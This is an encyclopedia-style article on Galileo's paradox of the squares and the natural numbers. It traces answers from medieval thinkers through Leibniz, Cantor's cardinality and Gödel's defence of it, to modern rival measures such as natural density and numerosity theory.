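# Galileo's paradox of the squares and the comparison of infinite sizes

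## Galileo's argument about the squares and the numbers

Galileo's paradox is a puzzle about the sizes of infinite collections. The perfect squares (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) seem to be fewer than the whole numbers (1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), because most whole numbers are not squares. Yet every whole number has exactly one square, so there also seem to be as many squares as whole numbers. Galileo Galilei set out the puzzle in *Two New Sciences* (1638) and concluded that no infinite collection is larger than, smaller than or equal to another. Most mathematicians now follow Georg Cantor, who defined two collections as equal in size if their members can be paired one to one. By some other measures, there are fewer squares than whole numbers. Philosophers face the same conflict in ethics when they try to rank possible worlds that contain infinitely many people.

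*Two New Sciences* is a conversation among three men: Salviati, who speaks for Galileo; Sagredo, an intelligent layman; and Simplicio, who defends Aristotle. The two sciences are the strength of materials and kinematics, the study of motion (Huffman, *Mathematical Treasure*). Infinity comes up in the discussion of the strength of materials, when Salviati tries to explain why solid bodies hold together. He proposes that a solid contains infinitely many tiny vacua and that nature's resistance to a vacuum binds it (Parker, *Philosophical Method and Galileo's Paradox of Infinity*, 2008). For this to work, bodies must consist of infinitely many indivisible parts. Simplicio objects that a long line would then contain more points than a short one, although both contain infinitely many, so something would be greater than infinity, which he finds incomprehensible. Salviati replies that people go wrong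 when they give the infinite the properties of the finite, and he uses the numbers to prove it.

### The argument and the figures

The speakers use "numbers" to mean the positive whole numbers. A square is the result of multiplying a number by itself, and that number is the square's root.

Salviati first gets Simplicio to agree that the numbers, squares and non-squares together, are more than the squares alone. Then he asks how many squares there are. There must be as many as there are roots, since each square has one root and each root has one square. But every number is a root, because multiplying any number by itself gives a square. So there are as many roots as numbers, and therefore as many squares as numbers, which contradicts what Simplicio agreed to at the start. The pairing looks like this:

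| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | ... |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its square | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 | ... |

Salviati adds that there are 10 squares up to 100, a tenth of the numbers. Up to 10,000 there are 100, a hundredth, and up to a million there are 1,000, a thousandth. In general, about √n of the first n numbers are squares, so their share is about 1/√n and shrinks towards zero as n grows.

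The figures make the result more startling, but the contradiction does not need them, as Mancosu (2009) points out in *Measuring the Size of Infinite Collections of Natural Numbers*. A single non-square, say 2, is enough for Salviati's opening step. The even numbers do not thin out at all, since they make up half of the numbers however far one counts, and yet matching n with 2n pairs them with all the numbers. One can even strike out nothing but the number 1. What remains is nearly everything, and matching n with n + 1 still pairs it with the full list. The thinning out is a separate fact, about finite stretches of the numbers. (Natural density, a later measure, is the limit of just such shares.)

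Sagredo reasons that if the squares match the numbers only in the infinite, and the proportion of numbers that are squares keeps falling as one counts higher, then counting higher leads away from infinity. Salviati later suggests that if any number deserves to be called infinite, it is 1, which equals its own square, cube and every other power.

### Two principles of size

Stating the conflict exactly requires three terms. A set is a collection of things, called its members. One set is a proper part of another if the other contains all its members and at least one more. A one-to-one correspondence, or bijection, between two sets pairs each member of either set with exactly one member of the other. The squares are a proper part of the numbers, and matching each number n with n² is a one-to-one correspondence between them.

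Galileo relied on two principles without spelling them out:

- The bijection principle: two sets have the same size exactly when a one-to-one correspondence exists between them.
- The part-whole principle: a set is always larger than any of its proper parts.

Philosophers also call the part-whole principle Euclid's principle, because "the whole is greater than the part" is one of the common notions in Euclid's *Elements*. They also call the bijection principle Hume's principle, after a remark by David Hume about when two numbers are equal, though Parker notes that Hume dismissed the infinite.

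The two principles give consistent answers for finite sets. As Levey (2015) notes in *Comparability of Infinities and Infinite Multitude in Galileo and Leibniz*, no finite set has a one-to-one correspondence with a proper part of itself. For example, the squares among the numbers from 1 to 10 are 1, 4 and 9, and any one-to-one pairing of these three with numbers in the whole set leaves seven numbers unpaired. With infinite sets, what is left over depends on the pairing. Pairing each square with itself leaves out 2, 3, 5, 6 and infinitely many other numbers, but pairing each square with its root leaves out none. The part-whole principle therefore implies that there are more numbers than squares, while the bijection principle implies that there are not, so accepting both principles for all sets leads to a contradiction.

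Nobody had needed to choose between the two principles because the collections that people count in daily life are finite. Parker argues that, for this reason, both principles are part of a single ordinary concept of "how many", and that people distinguish them only when they analyse the concept afterwards.

### What Galileo concluded

Salviati concludes that there are infinitely many numbers, squares and roots, and that the words "equal", "greater" and "less" apply only to finite quantities. He gives Simplicio a corresponding answer about his lines. Each line contains infinitely many points, so the longer one does not contain more points than the shorter one, or fewer, or just as many.

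Galileo held that the part-whole principle does not apply to infinite sets, and neither does the principle that two sets are equal in number if their members can be paired one to one. He would therefore call the squares and the numbers neither equal nor unequal. This differs from the view that all infinities are equal, which the mathematician Giuseppe Peano held for some years. In 1891, as Ternullo and Fascitiello (2022) recount in *Peano's Conception of a Single Infinite Cardinality*, Peano assigned every infinite class the same number, ∞, with ∞ + ∞ = ∞, and remarked that the rule that a part has fewer members than the whole fails when the whole is infinite. On his view, there are as many squares as numbers.

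How far Galileo meant the ban to reach is open to dispute. In the part of the book on falling bodies, he draws parallel lines across a figure to match instants of time with degrees of speed, and infers that there are "just as many" of one as of the other, though there are infinitely many of each. Levey takes this as evidence that the ban covers only collections that are unbounded in total magnitude, as the numbers are, and allows comparisons between the infinitely many points inside a bounded figure. But Simplicio's lines are bounded, and Salviati explicitly applies the ban to them. It seems simpler to suppose that Galileo's practice did not match his doctrine. The narrower ban would not have saved both principles anyway, as Levey himself shows with the diagonal of a square. Parallel lines drawn from the diagonal to one side pair all the points of the diagonal with all the points of the side,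 but the side covers only part of the diagonal when rotated onto it.

The contradiction shows only that the two principles cannot both hold for infinite sets, not that both fail, so Galileo gave up more than he had to. Parker defends him on a narrower point, arguing that a concept of size that includes both principles cannot apply to the infinite, and that Galileo never considered a concept with only one of them.

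### Earlier answers

The idea that infinities cannot differ in size is much older than Galileo. In the sixth century Philoponus used it to argue that the world had a beginning. If the world had no beginning, infinitely many men and infinitely many horses would already have lived, and together they would come to twice infinity, which Philoponus thought impossible.

When a pupil asked the ninth-century mathematician and philosopher Thabit ibn Qurra about the common claim that one infinite cannot be greater than another, he answered that it was false. He said that the even numbers and the odd numbers are both infinite and equal to each other, and that each is half of all the numbers, because one of every two consecutive numbers is even and the other is odd. Similarly, the multiples of three are a third of all the numbers, because every three consecutive numbers include one, and the multiples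 of four are a quarter. Mancosu thinks this may be the first arithmetic of infinite collections, but warns against reading the bijection principle into it, since Thabit seems to be thinking of how often a kind of number turns up. The text does not show what he would have thought of pairing n with 2n. His reasoning also gives no fraction for the squares, because the gaps between them keep growing.

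Robert Grosseteste took a similar view in Latin Europe, in *De Luce* (about 1220). He wrote that some infinites are greater than others, and that the collection of all numbers exceeds the collection of even numbers by the odd ones. He also held that halving each of the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, ... gives a collection that is half the original. Each half pairs with exactly one of the original numbers, so either Grosseteste did not think such a pairing made two collections equal, or he was comparing their sums and not how many members they had.

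Around 1302, John Duns Scotus compared the odd and the even numbers with all the numbers. He and Nicole Oresme, later in the fourteenth century, reached the same conclusion Galileo would. Mancosu reports that they accepted infinite collections but denied that "greater", "less" and "equal" apply to them. Oresme's reasoning is close to Salviati's. The odd numbers have a first, a second, a third and so on without end, just as all the numbers do, so the odd numbers are not fewer. Galileo gave the problem its classic form, but a way to resolve it already existed. Around 1346, Gregory of Rimini had distinguished two senses of "larger", one for each principle. According to Parker, Gregory still regarded the sense based on pairing as the proper one.

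### Leibniz and Maignan

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz made notes on *Two New Sciences* in 1672 and would not give up the principle that the whole is greater than the part. He thought the argument left two options. Either the principle fails in the infinite, which he took to be Galileo's opinion, or an infinity is not one thing and not a whole. Leibniz chose the second. There are infinitely many numbers, in the sense that there are more of them than any number one can name, but on his view they do not form a single whole that could have a size. The numbers and their squares are therefore not a counterexample to the principle, because it applies only to wholes.

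Leibniz's argument, which van Atten (2011) reconstructs in *A note on Leibniz's argument against infinite wholes*, is a proof by contradiction. Leibniz first supposes that the numbers form a whole. The squares are then equal to a part of it. But the squares also pair off with the numbers, so they are equal to the whole. The part is therefore equal to the whole, which is absurd, so the numbers do not form a whole. Van Atten, like Bertrand Russell before him, objects that the argument uses "equal" in two senses. The squares are equal to a part of the numbers in the sense that they are that part, but they are equal to the whole only in the sense that a pairing exists. Herbert Breger, a Leibniz scholar, has replied that the two senses differ only if there are infinite wholes, which is the point at issue. Van Atten answers that Leibniz supposes an infinite whole at the start, and that the ambiguity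 arises under that supposition.

The answer looks right but incomplete. A defender of Leibniz could still avoid the ambiguity by treating both principles as claims about the same notion of size. The contradiction is then real, but one can remove it by giving up the bijection principle, the part-whole principle, or the assumption that the numbers form a whole. Leibniz would need a further reason for giving up the last of these.

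Leibniz's choice also creates a difficulty for lines and bodies. A line contains infinitely many points, and Leibniz believed that every body is actually divided into infinitely many parts, so Levey points out that by the same reasoning no body would be a whole either. Whether Leibniz kept the bijection principle is less clear. Mancosu quotes a passage in which he grants that every even number can be paired with an odd number but denies that the two multitudes can accurately be called equal. Leibniz wrote the passage on a slip of paper kept with his copy of a 1706 letter and crossed it out, so Levey hesitates to treat it as Leibniz's considered view.

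Emmanuel Maignan (1601–1676), a friar who taught mathematics and philosophy in Toulouse, defended infinite wholes and the part-whole principle together. The belief that "greater" and "smaller" apply only to finite things was widespread, he allowed, but it rested on a false notion of infinity. All the possible eyes of all possible human beings are twice as many as the human beings. Against Galileo's remark that most numbers are not squares, Maignan wrote the non-squares in a row and squared repeatedly down each column:

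| Non-squares | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | ... |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared once | 9 | 25 | 36 | 49 | 64 | ... |
| Squared twice | 81 | 625 | 1,296 | 2,401 | 4,096 | ... |

Every number below the top row is a square, so each non-square has infinitely many squares under it, and Maignan concluded that the squares are far more numerous than the non-squares. (He left out 2, which for some reason he took to be a square. With a column for 2, the grid contains every number above 1 exactly once.) Maignan saw that this conflicts with counting in the usual order, which puts the non-squares in the majority. He maintained that his count was no less precise than Galileo's and left it to God to know how both could be true.

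He denied that pairing the squares with their roots makes the squares as many as the numbers, since not every root is a square. Mancosu observes that this comes close to counting two collections as equal only when they are the same collection, and that such a standard is useless for comparing the even numbers with the odd ones. The part-whole principle doesn't help with that comparison, or with comparing the squares and the non-squares, because in each case neither set is part of the other.

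## Cantor's definition of size by pairing

Galileo and Leibniz took the pairing of the squares with the numbers as a reason to deny that infinite collections have comparable sizes. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians came to regard such pairings as a normal feature of infinite sets. The Bohemian mathematician Bernard Bolzano recognised that the bijection principle and the part-whole principle conflict for every infinite set but no finite one, though, as Parker notes, he did not use this to define infinity. Richard Dedekind did so in 1888, defining a set as infinite if it has a one-to-one correspondence with a proper part of itself, and finite otherwise. The whole numbers are infinite by this definition because matching n with n² pairs them with the squares.

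The definition does not mention counting, which suited Dedekind, who wanted to build the natural numbers out of sets. It still picks out the same sets as the ordinary notion of infinity. No finite set pairs off with a proper part of itself. From a set that is infinite in the ordinary sense, one can choose a first member, a second, a third and so on without end. Now pair the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on, and pair every member outside this sequence with itself. That is a one-to-one correspondence between the whole set and the same set without its first chosen member. (Making infinitely many choices requires a weak form of the axiom of choice, one of the standard axioms of set theory.)

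### Equal, smaller and larger

Cantor used pairings to compare infinite sets with each other. He called the size of a set its "power" and later its "cardinal number", and mathematicians now usually call it cardinality. The definitions are short:

- Two sets have the same cardinality if a one-to-one correspondence exists between them.
- A set A is at most as large as a set B if a one-to-one correspondence exists between A and B, or between A and a part of B.
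- A is smaller than B if A is at most as large as B and the two do not have the same cardinality.

Two sets have the same cardinality if at least one pairing matches all their members one to one, even if other pairings leave some out. Pairing each square with itself leaves the non-squares unmatched, so it shows only that there are at most as many squares as numbers. Pairing n with n² matches every number with a square, so the two sets have the same cardinality. The non-squares have it too, since listing them in order (2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, ...) pairs them with 1, 2, 3, .... There are therefore as many squares as non-squares, which the part-whole principle could not settle because neither set contains the other.

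Two theorems make this a workable ordering of sizes. First, if A is at most as large as B and B is at most as large as A, then a one-to-one correspondence exists between them. This needs a proof because the two pairings may be unrelated. Second, given the axiom of choice, at least one of any two sets is at most as large as the other.

Sets that pair off with the natural numbers are countably infinite. In practice, this means that one can write their members in a single list on which every member has a definite finite place. The fractions look like a poor candidate, because between any two of them there is another, so no fraction has a next larger one. But the list does not have to follow order of size. Take the positive fractions in lowest terms, group them by the sum of numerator and denominator, and write out one group after another:

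| Numerator plus denominator | Fractions | Places on the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1/1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2, 2/1 | 2–3 |
| 4 | 1/3, 3/1 | 4–5 |
| 5 | 1/4, 2/3, 3/2, 4/1 | 6–9 |
| 6 | 1/5, 5/1 | 10–11 |
| 7 | 1/6, 2/5, 3/4, 4/3, 5/2, 6/1 | 12–17 |

The group for 4 omits 2/2 because it equals 1/1. Each group is finite, so every positive fraction has a place in the list; 3/4, for example, is 14th. The list can be extended to include zero and the negative fractions by starting with 0 and following each positive fraction with its negative.

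### The diagonal argument

If every infinite set were countable, the new definitions would add little to Peano's single number ∞. In 1873 Cantor wrote to Dedekind to ask whether the whole numbers pair off with the real numbers, which are all the numbers with a decimal expansion, including fractions, √2 and π. Cantor wrote that the question had "no special practical interest" for him and agreed with Dedekind that it did not deserve much effort. He soon proved that the two sets do not pair off, and in 1891 he published the simpler method of proof now known as the diagonal argument.

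Suppose that someone claims to have listed all the real numbers between 0 and 1, and that the list begins like this:

| Place | Number on the list | Digit on the diagonal | Digit of the new number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.**5**1408... | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.3**3**333... | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.70**5**21... | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.123**4**5... | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.9061**7**... | 7 | 5 |

The new number has a 4 wherever the diagonal digit is 5, and a 5 everywhere else, so it begins 0.45455. It differs from the first number on the list in the first decimal place, from the second in the second place, and from the nth in the nth place. The list therefore omits it. Putting it at the top of the list does not help, because the same procedure then produces another missing number. (Some numbers have two expansions, as 0.5 is also 0.4999..., but one of the two always ends in endless 9s and the other in endless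 0s, and the new number has neither digit.)

No list contains all the real numbers, so they are uncountable. The whole numbers are a part of the real numbers but cannot be paired one-to-one with all of them, so they are smaller in Cantor's sense. The diagonal procedure does not show that the fractions between 0 and 1 are uncountable, because the number it produces from a list of all of them is not a fraction.

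The same idea shows that any set has more subsets than members. Suppose someone matches each member of a set with one of its subsets, say 1 with {1, 2}, 2 with {3} and 3 with {1, 3}. The members that do not belong to their matched subsets form another subset, here {2}. This subset differs from the one matched with 1 over whether it contains 1, from the one matched with 2 over whether it contains 2, and so on, so the matching misses it. The argument also works for infinite sets. There are therefore more subsets of the whole numbers than whole numbers, and more sets of those subsets than subsets. The same step can always be repeated, so there is no largest size.

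Cantor's definition answers Galileo, who held that "greater", "less" and "equal" apply only to finite quantities. Under it, there are as many squares as whole numbers, and more real numbers than either. It also answers Simplicio's worry about lines. A line's length and the number of its points are different quantities, and a long line has as many points as a short one. Cantor found in 1877 that even a square has no more points than one of its sides. Roughly, the pairing interleaves the decimal digits of a point's two coordinates, matching (0.123..., 0.456...) with 0.142536....

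### What the definition gives up

A drawback of cardinality is that all infinite sets of whole numbers have the same size, which Cantor wrote as ℵ₀ (aleph-null). One can list the members of any such set in increasing order, which pairs them with 1, 2, 3 and so on. There are therefore as many powers of ten, starting from 10, as there are whole numbers, although only six of the first million numbers are such powers. There are also as many whole numbers above a million as there are whole numbers.

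Adding one member, or countably many, to a countably infinite set leaves its size unchanged, so ℵ₀ + 1 = ℵ₀ and ℵ₀ + ℵ₀ = ℵ₀. More generally, when one of two sizes is infinite and neither is zero, their sum and their product both equal the larger of the two. According to Bellomo (2016), in *Theories of size for infinite collections*, dissatisfaction with this arithmetic partly motivates theories that keep the part-whole principle. Subtracting ℵ₀ from ℵ₀ has no definite result. Removing the even numbers from the whole numbers leaves infinitely many, removing the numbers above 5 leaves five, and removing all of them leaves none.

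### Gödel's argument that there is no alternative

One could accept all of these theorems and still doubt that cardinality is what "how many" means for an infinite set. The logician Kurt Gödel (1947), in *What is Cantor's Continuum Problem?*, argued that it is. He wanted to ask how many points a line contains, and the question has a definite sense only if there is a single correct way to extend the concept of number to infinite sets. His argument has four steps:

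1. The number of objects in a class does not change if the objects stay the same and only their properties or relations change, such as their colours or their positions in space.
2. If a one-to-one correspondence exists between two sets of physical objects, A and B, then it is possible, at least in theory, to give each member of A the properties and relations of its partner in B.
3. A would then be indistinguishable from B and would have the same number. Since the changes did not affect A's number, A and B had the same number all along.
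4. A satisfactory concept of number cannot depend on the kind of objects counted, so what holds for physical objects holds for all sets.

Gödel's example is a square and a line segment, each completely filled with point-sized masses. The points of the two figures pair off, so one could rearrange the masses from the square to fill the segment exactly. The same reasoning applies to Galileo's squares. If one endless row of balls is labeled 1, 2, 3, ... and another is labeled 1, 4, 9, ..., repainting each label n in the first row as n² makes the two rows look exactly alike without adding or removing any balls. Gödel concluded that there is "hardly any choice left" but to accept Cantor's definition.

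Even if every step holds, the argument supports only half of the bijection principle. It shows that sets that pair off have equal numbers, but not that sets that don't pair off have unequal numbers. Peano's rule that every infinite class has the number ∞ is also consistent with all four steps. The argument does rule out the part-whole principle.

Mancosu replies that the opening premise already contains Cantor's answer. Nobody disputes the premise for finite sets, but someone can reject it for infinite sets without contradiction by measuring them by numerosity, a rival measure that obeys the part-whole principle. Numerosity depends on how one groups the members into successive finite batches, and regrouping an infinite set can change the result.

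That is correct, but refusing the premise is costly when the objects are physical. It would mean that moving balls around, without creating or destroying any, can change how many there are. A defender of the part-whole principle might do better to accept the premise and deny that indistinguishable sets must have the same number. Parker, in *Gödel's Argument for Cantor's Cardinals*, identifies this as a tacit assumption in the argument. Two sets whose members look alike may still differ in their relations to each other, and in particular one may be part of the other. Parker imagines that humanity lasts for ever and that Satan offers to torture either everyone born on a Wednesday or everyone born on a Monday, Wednesday or Friday. The two groups pair off, yet the second option seems worse because it has more victims. Making each victim in the larger group look exactly like a partner in the smaller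 one would not make it any better. (The example relies on a moral intuition that anonymity, a principle in the ethics of infinite worlds, contradicts.)

The step from physical objects to all sets is also weak. Nobody can change the number 2 into 4, and Parker (2017), in *Gödel's Argument for Cantorian Cardinality*, considers the inference invalid beyond repair. Gödel bases it on the claim that a concept of number should not vary with the kind of thing counted. But a person could reasonably use pairing for some purposes and inclusion for others, as Gödel himself seems to have done. Later in his paper, he writes that new axioms of set theory "increase the number of decidable propositions". Parker points out that the set of decidable propositions is countably infinite both before and after the axioms are added, so the number increases only in the sense that the new set includes the old one and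 more.

### Discovery or useful extension

Parker concludes from such cases that, before Cantor, the concept of "how many" was unsettled for infinite sets, because nothing in it determined which of the two conflicting principles to keep. On this view, Cantor articulated an extremely useful extension of the concept rather than discovering the one true meaning of number for infinite sets. Parker compares the choice with the one geometers faced over Euclid's parallel postulate, which also seemed undeniable until Gauss and Lobachevsky developed a geometry without it.

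Cantor's own work gives this view some support, because it extends finite number in two ways: by cardinality and by ordinal numbers, which depend on the order of a set's members. Writing all the squares first and then all the non-squares gives a sequence with a larger ordinal number than the squares alone, but the same cardinality. Cantor applied the phrase "number of elements" to ordinals before he applied it to cardinality, and he did not call cardinality a kind of number in print until 1887. But in 1891 he wrote that the powers (cardinalities) were the "unique and necessary" generalisation of the finite cardinal numbers, so he would not have accepted Parker's description.

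By 1887 cardinality had proved useful. Cantor's proof that the real numbers are uncountable also showed that most of them are transcendental, meaning they solve no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. One can list all such equations, as one can list the fractions, and each has finitely many solutions, so the numbers that solve one are countable. Cantor also found that a countable set of points on a line has zero length. For example, one can cover the first fraction on the list with an interval of length 1/2,000, the second with one of 1/4,000, the third with one of 1/8,000, and so on. The intervals cover every fraction, but their lengths add up to 1/1,000, and one can make the total as small as one likes by starting with a shorter interval.

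Gödel's defenders can appeal to this usefulness. Bellomo notes that, just after the argument, Gödel says that one can extend arithmetic to infinite numbers "again without any arbitrariness". The word "again" suggests that he was claiming only that Cantor's definition is the one extension that is not arbitrary. If so, Mancosu would have to show that the consistent rival he points to is also not arbitrary.

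Parker (2013) supplies an argument for this weaker claim, although he rejects Gödel's. In *Set Size and the Part–Whole Principle*, he holds that any theory of size that keeps the part-whole principle must be either very weak or largely arbitrary and misleading. One of his examples starts with a point marked on a circle, then another one radian (about 57 degrees) further round, and so on without end. The marks never land on the same point twice, because a full turn is 2π radians and π is irrational. Turning the whole set by one radian moves every mark to where the next one was and leaves the first position empty. The turned set is a proper part of the original, so by the part-whole principle it is smaller, although the turn has not changed the distance between any two marks.

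Turning the set in two steps of half a radian makes things worse. After the first step, the marks have no point in common with either the original set or the final one. If the theory compares all three sets, then at least one of the two steps must have changed the size, but the part-whole principle does not determine which. A theory can avoid the choice by calling some of the sets incomparable, but it is then weak in the way Parker describes. Bellomo objects that rotation preserves area, which is not the same as the number of points, and that structures with a great deal in common can differ in cardinality too. The second objection misses its target, I think it is fair to say, only

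 narrowly: the structures in question share many properties, whereas the turned marks are an exact copy of the original ones, and exact copies always have the same cardinality.

A bolder defence of Gödel is that the bijection principle was part of the concept of number from the start. Bellomo credits this suggestion to the philosopher Luca Incurvati and replies that its defenders would need to show that the concept includes the principle for all sets, not only finite ones. Lanzet (2023) defends a related thesis, that for two sets to be the same size is just for a one-to-one correspondence to exist between them, and argues that a series of objections by the philosopher Bruno Whittle fails to refute it. But defeating those objections does not show that the thesis is true, and the part-whole principle is at least as plausibly part of the ordinary concept. The argument from arbitrariness is better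 because it does not depend on what people meant by "how many" before Cantor. It gives a reason to prefer cardinality for most mathematical purposes, but no reason to think that every other measure of infinite sets is mistaken.

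## Measures on which the squares are fewer than the numbers

Bernard Bolzano denied that two infinite collections must be equal in size if their members can be paired one to one. In *Paradoxes of the Infinite* (written in 1848), he compared the quantities between 0 and 5 with those between 0 and 12. The equation 5y = 12x pairs each x in the first interval with exactly one y in the second. Bolzano still held that the second interval contains more quantities, because the first is only a part of it.

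Bolzano held that collections of equal size must pair off, but that a pairing proves equality only together with some further reason, such as the same "determining ground" or way of being formed. He did not explain "determining ground", but Trlifajová (2017), in *Bolzano's Infinite Quantities*, infers from his examples that he meant distance. In one pairing, 3 and 4 are 1 apart, but their partners, 7.2 and 9.6, are 2.4 apart, so the pairing stretches the interval. The quantities between 7 and 8 pair off with those between 12 and 13 without any stretching, and Bolzano did count those two collections as equal.

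Distance does not settle every case. Bolzano wrote that an endless straight line starting at a point a is greater than the part of it that starts further along, at b. Yet sliding the line forward by the distance from a to b lays it exactly over that part. The line from a therefore contains more points than the line from b by the part-whole principle, but equally many by the rule about distance.

Bolzano's treatment of Galileo's example also supports the part-whole principle less than one might expect. He compared the sums 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + ... and 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + ... and concluded that the second is infinitely greater, but that both have the same number of terms, since squaring a term changes only its magnitude. But he held that dropping the first n terms of 1 + 1 + 1 + ... makes the sum smaller by exactly n. Cantor admired Bolzano's book but called the sections with these calculations "unfounded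 and erroneous".

Several modern measures still use endless sums to count. The sum for the squares has a 1 for each square and a 0 for every other number, which gives 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + ..., while the sum for all the numbers is 1 + 1 + 1 + .... The measures start from the running totals of such sums.

### Natural density

Natural density divides each running total by the number of terms so far. If A(n) is how many of the numbers from 1 to n belong to a set A, then the density of A is

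d(A) = lim A(n)/n as n → ∞.

The even numbers have density 1/2 and the multiples of three have density 1/3, the same fractions that Thabit ibn Qurra gave. The squares have density 0, because their share of the first n numbers approaches zero as n grows.

Measured by density, the squares are fewer than the numbers, but this does not follow from the part-whole principle. Density satisfies neither of Galileo's two principles, as Wenmackers (2024) notes in *On the limits of comparing subset sizes within N*. The even numbers pair off with all the numbers but have half their density, which violates the bijection principle. Removing the number 1 leaves n − 1 of the first n numbers, a share that tends to 1 as n grows, so the numbers without 1 have the same density as all the numbers, which violates the part-whole principle. The primes, the cubes and the set containing only 7 all have density 0, like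 the squares.

Some sets, such as the numbers that begin with the digit 1, have no density. There are 111 such numbers up to 199, which is more than half. None of the next 800 numbers begin with 1, so by 999 the share has fallen to 1/9. It continues to swing between about 5/9 and 1/9 forever.

Density also depends on the order in which one lists the numbers. Suppose that squares and non-squares take turns:

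1, 2, 4, 3, 9, 5, 16, 6, 25, 7, ...

Listing squares and non-squares alternately (1, 2, 4, 3, 9, 5, ...) still includes every number exactly once, but half of the entries are now squares. Putting nine squares before each non-square would raise the share to nine tenths. Density therefore measures how often squares turn up in a particular order, which makes it a poor measure of how many there are.

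### Numerosity

In 2003 the mathematicians Vieri Benci and Mauro Di Nasso published a theory that uses the running totals without dividing them. They called its sizes numerosities. Błaszczyk (2021), in *Galileo's paradox and numerosities*, gives a simpler version for sets of whole numbers. It starts by counting the members of each set up to 1, up to 2, up to 3 and so on:

| Members up to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | ... |
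| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All numbers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | ... |
| Numbers without 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | ... |
| Even numbers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | ... |
| Odd numbers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | ... |
| Squares | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | ... |

Each endless row then counts as a single number, and rows are added or multiplied column by column. The row for a set with two members eventually becomes 2, 2, 2, ... and stands for the ordinary number 2. The row for an infinite set stands for an infinite number. If α is the number for the top row, which represents all the numbers, then the set of all numbers except 1 has numerosity α − 1, because each entry in its row is one lower.

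When comparing two rows, it seems reasonable to ignore any finite number of columns. This is enough to rank the squares below all the numbers, since the squares are behind in every column after the first. This rule does not settle the comparison between the even and odd numbers, because their rows agree in every even column and the odd numbers lead by one in every odd column.

A free ultrafilter decides all such cases at once. It sorts the sets of columns into "large" and "small" under these rules:

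- Of any set of columns and its complement, exactly one is large.
- A set that contains a large set is large, and the columns that two large sets share form a large set.
- No finite set is large.

Two rows are equal if they agree on a large set of columns, and one is smaller than another if its entries are smaller on a large set of columns. Any two rows are then comparable.

The part-whole principle holds for every free ultrafilter. Suppose A is a proper subset of B, and let m be the smallest member of B that is not in A. From column m onwards, B's entry is at least one higher than A's. Only finitely many columns come before m, so the columns from m onwards form a large set, and A has the smaller numerosity.

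The number of squares up to n is the whole part of √n, so the numerosity of the squares is the whole part of √α, where α is the numerosity of the positive integers. This is infinite, but infinitely many times smaller than α. The numerosity of the cubes is the whole part of the cube root of α, so numerosity distinguishes the cubes from the squares, whereas density is zero for both. Sets with the same numerosity can always be paired off one to one, but some sets that can be paired off, such as the squares and the positive integers, differ in numerosity.

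Forti (2022) writes in *A Euclidean comparison theory for the size of sets* that defenders of the theory value it mainly for its arithmetic. In *Numbers and numerosities*, Benci (2025) traces this arithmetic to the part-whole principle. When a is at most b, a + x = b has exactly one solution, so subtraction has a definite result, which it lacks for Cantor's infinite cardinals. The theory also allows fractions such as 1/α, which is greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction.

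### What depends on the ultrafilter

If the even columns form a large set, there are as many even numbers as odd ones, α/2 of each. If the odd columns form a large set, α is an odd number and there is one more odd number than there are even numbers. The two numerosities add up to α in both cases, but the even and odd numbers themselves don't determine which case holds.

Wenmackers describes a set whose size can change by much more than one depending on the choice of free ultrafilter. It includes 3 and 4, leaves out 5 to 16, includes 17 to 256, leaves out 257 to 65,536, and so on, with each stretch ending at the square of the number where the previous one ended. Up to 256, the set has 242 members, while there are only 16 squares. Up to 65,536, it still has 242 members, but there are 256 squares. Some free ultrafilters therefore make this set almost as numerous as all the numbers, and others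 make it less numerous than the squares.

The axiom of choice guarantees that free ultrafilters exist, but mathematicians have proved that nobody can give an explicit example of one, so nobody can settle a comparison by inspecting one. They can require, for instance, that the even numbers make up exactly half of the numbers and that the squares number exactly √α, but infinitely many other comparisons remain open.

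Any free ultrafilter works for sets of whole numbers. The full theory of 2003 also covers other countable sets, by giving each member a numerical label, and it requires a special kind of ultrafilter, called selective. The existence of selective ultrafilters cannot be proved from the standard axioms of set theory, but it follows from the continuum hypothesis, which states that no set is larger than the whole numbers and smaller than the real numbers. The choice of labels also matters, because different ways of labelling the fractions give them different numerosities.

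### Parker's objection and the replies

Parker's argument about the marks on a circle also works with whole numbers. Adding 1 to every member of {0, 2, 4, ...} gives {1, 3, 5, ...}, and adding 1 again gives {2, 4, 6, ...}. The third set is the first without 0, so it is smaller by exactly one member, and no size lies between the two. In numerosity theory the set of odd numbers must therefore have the same size as either the first set or the third, although both shifts add 1 to every member.

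Benci and Di Nasso also require the even numbers to make up half of 1, 2, 3, ..., which makes the set of odd numbers the same size as {2, 4, 6, ...}. Parker answers that it would be just as reasonable to require the even numbers to make up half of 0, 1, 2, ..., which would make the set of odd numbers the same size as {0, 2, 4, ...}. Choosing between these requirements amounts to preferring 1 or 0 as the starting point.

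He explains the harm with an example about lunch. Meal A is free, meal B is A plus a side dish for a dollar, and meal C also costs a dollar but is not comparable with either. Someone who arbitrarily ranks C above A pays a dollar for nothing. An arbitrary ranking of sets misleads similarly, because it mixes real facts about the sets with stipulations without showing which are which.

One reply is that numerosity theory rightly leaves such questions open. Parker accepts that it leaves them open, but then the theory is too weak to compare simple sets, and each particular assignment of numerosities still depends on arbitrary choices. Another reply is that Cantor's theory has gaps too, since the standard axioms do not settle the continuum hypothesis. Parker answers convincingly that the continuum hypothesis is a claim about which pairings exist, so a complete account of the sets would settle it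 but would still not determine whether the even numbers are as numerous as the odd ones.

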